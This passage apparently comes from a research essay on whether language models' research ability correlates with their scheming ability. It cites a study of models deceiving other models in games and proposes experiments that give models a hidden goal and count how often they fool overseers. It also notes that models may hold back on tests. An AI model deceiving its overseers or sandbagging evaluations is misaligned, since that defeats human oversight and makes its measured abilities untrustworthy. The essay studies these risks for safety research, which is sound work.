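None of these studies measures AI research ability and scheming ability in the same models. Scores on exams and programming tasks are a rough substitute for research ability, and success at Werewolves is an even rougher one for scheming. *Scheming Ability in LLM-to-LLM Strategic Interactions* (2025) measured how well four models deceived another model in two games. In one game, three of the four succeeded every time when told to scheme, so that game can't show which of the three was best.

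To measure research ability, a better study would give many models unpublished problems that require them to form hypotheses, run experiments and judge the results. To measure scheming skill, the researchers would assign every model the same hidden goal in a sealed test environment and have the same overseers try to catch it. Each model would need many attempts, because a single attempt, like a single lie from a human volunteer, is a noisy measure. Assigning the goal would separate skill from propensity, which the researchers could measure in other runs without assigning a goal. They would also have to make sure that the models were trying, since a model that refused or held back would look like a poor schemer.

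The study would need more models than most of this research has used. If it found a correlation of .50 across ten independent models, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about -.20 to .85. With 40 models, the range would be about .20 to .70. The models should come from several developers and from a short period, so that differences between old and new models don't dominate the result.

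The researchers could then ask whether research and scheming are related among equally capable models. If *r* is the correlation between the two, and *a* and *b* are their correlations with general capability, the correlation that remains is:

(*r* − *a* × *b*) ÷ √((1 − *a*²)(1 − *b*²))

Suppose *r* is .80, and *a* and *b* are both .85. Among models of equal general capability, the correlation would then be only about .28, so the better researchers would be only slightly better schemers on average. This would suggest that the two abilities can separate. But a laboratory that wants a better AI researcher will probably get it by using a more capable model, and in that case the .80 correlation is more relevant.

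A training experiment would give clearer evidence than any correlation. The strategy guide for Werewolves and the training in persuasion both improved a social skill without improving general capability as much. But the hopeful argument depends on improving research ability while scheming skill stays low. To test this, researchers could train some copies of a model on research tasks and measure how well every copy schemes before and after. They should focus mainly on how often the copies fool the overseers, not on how the copies rank against other models.
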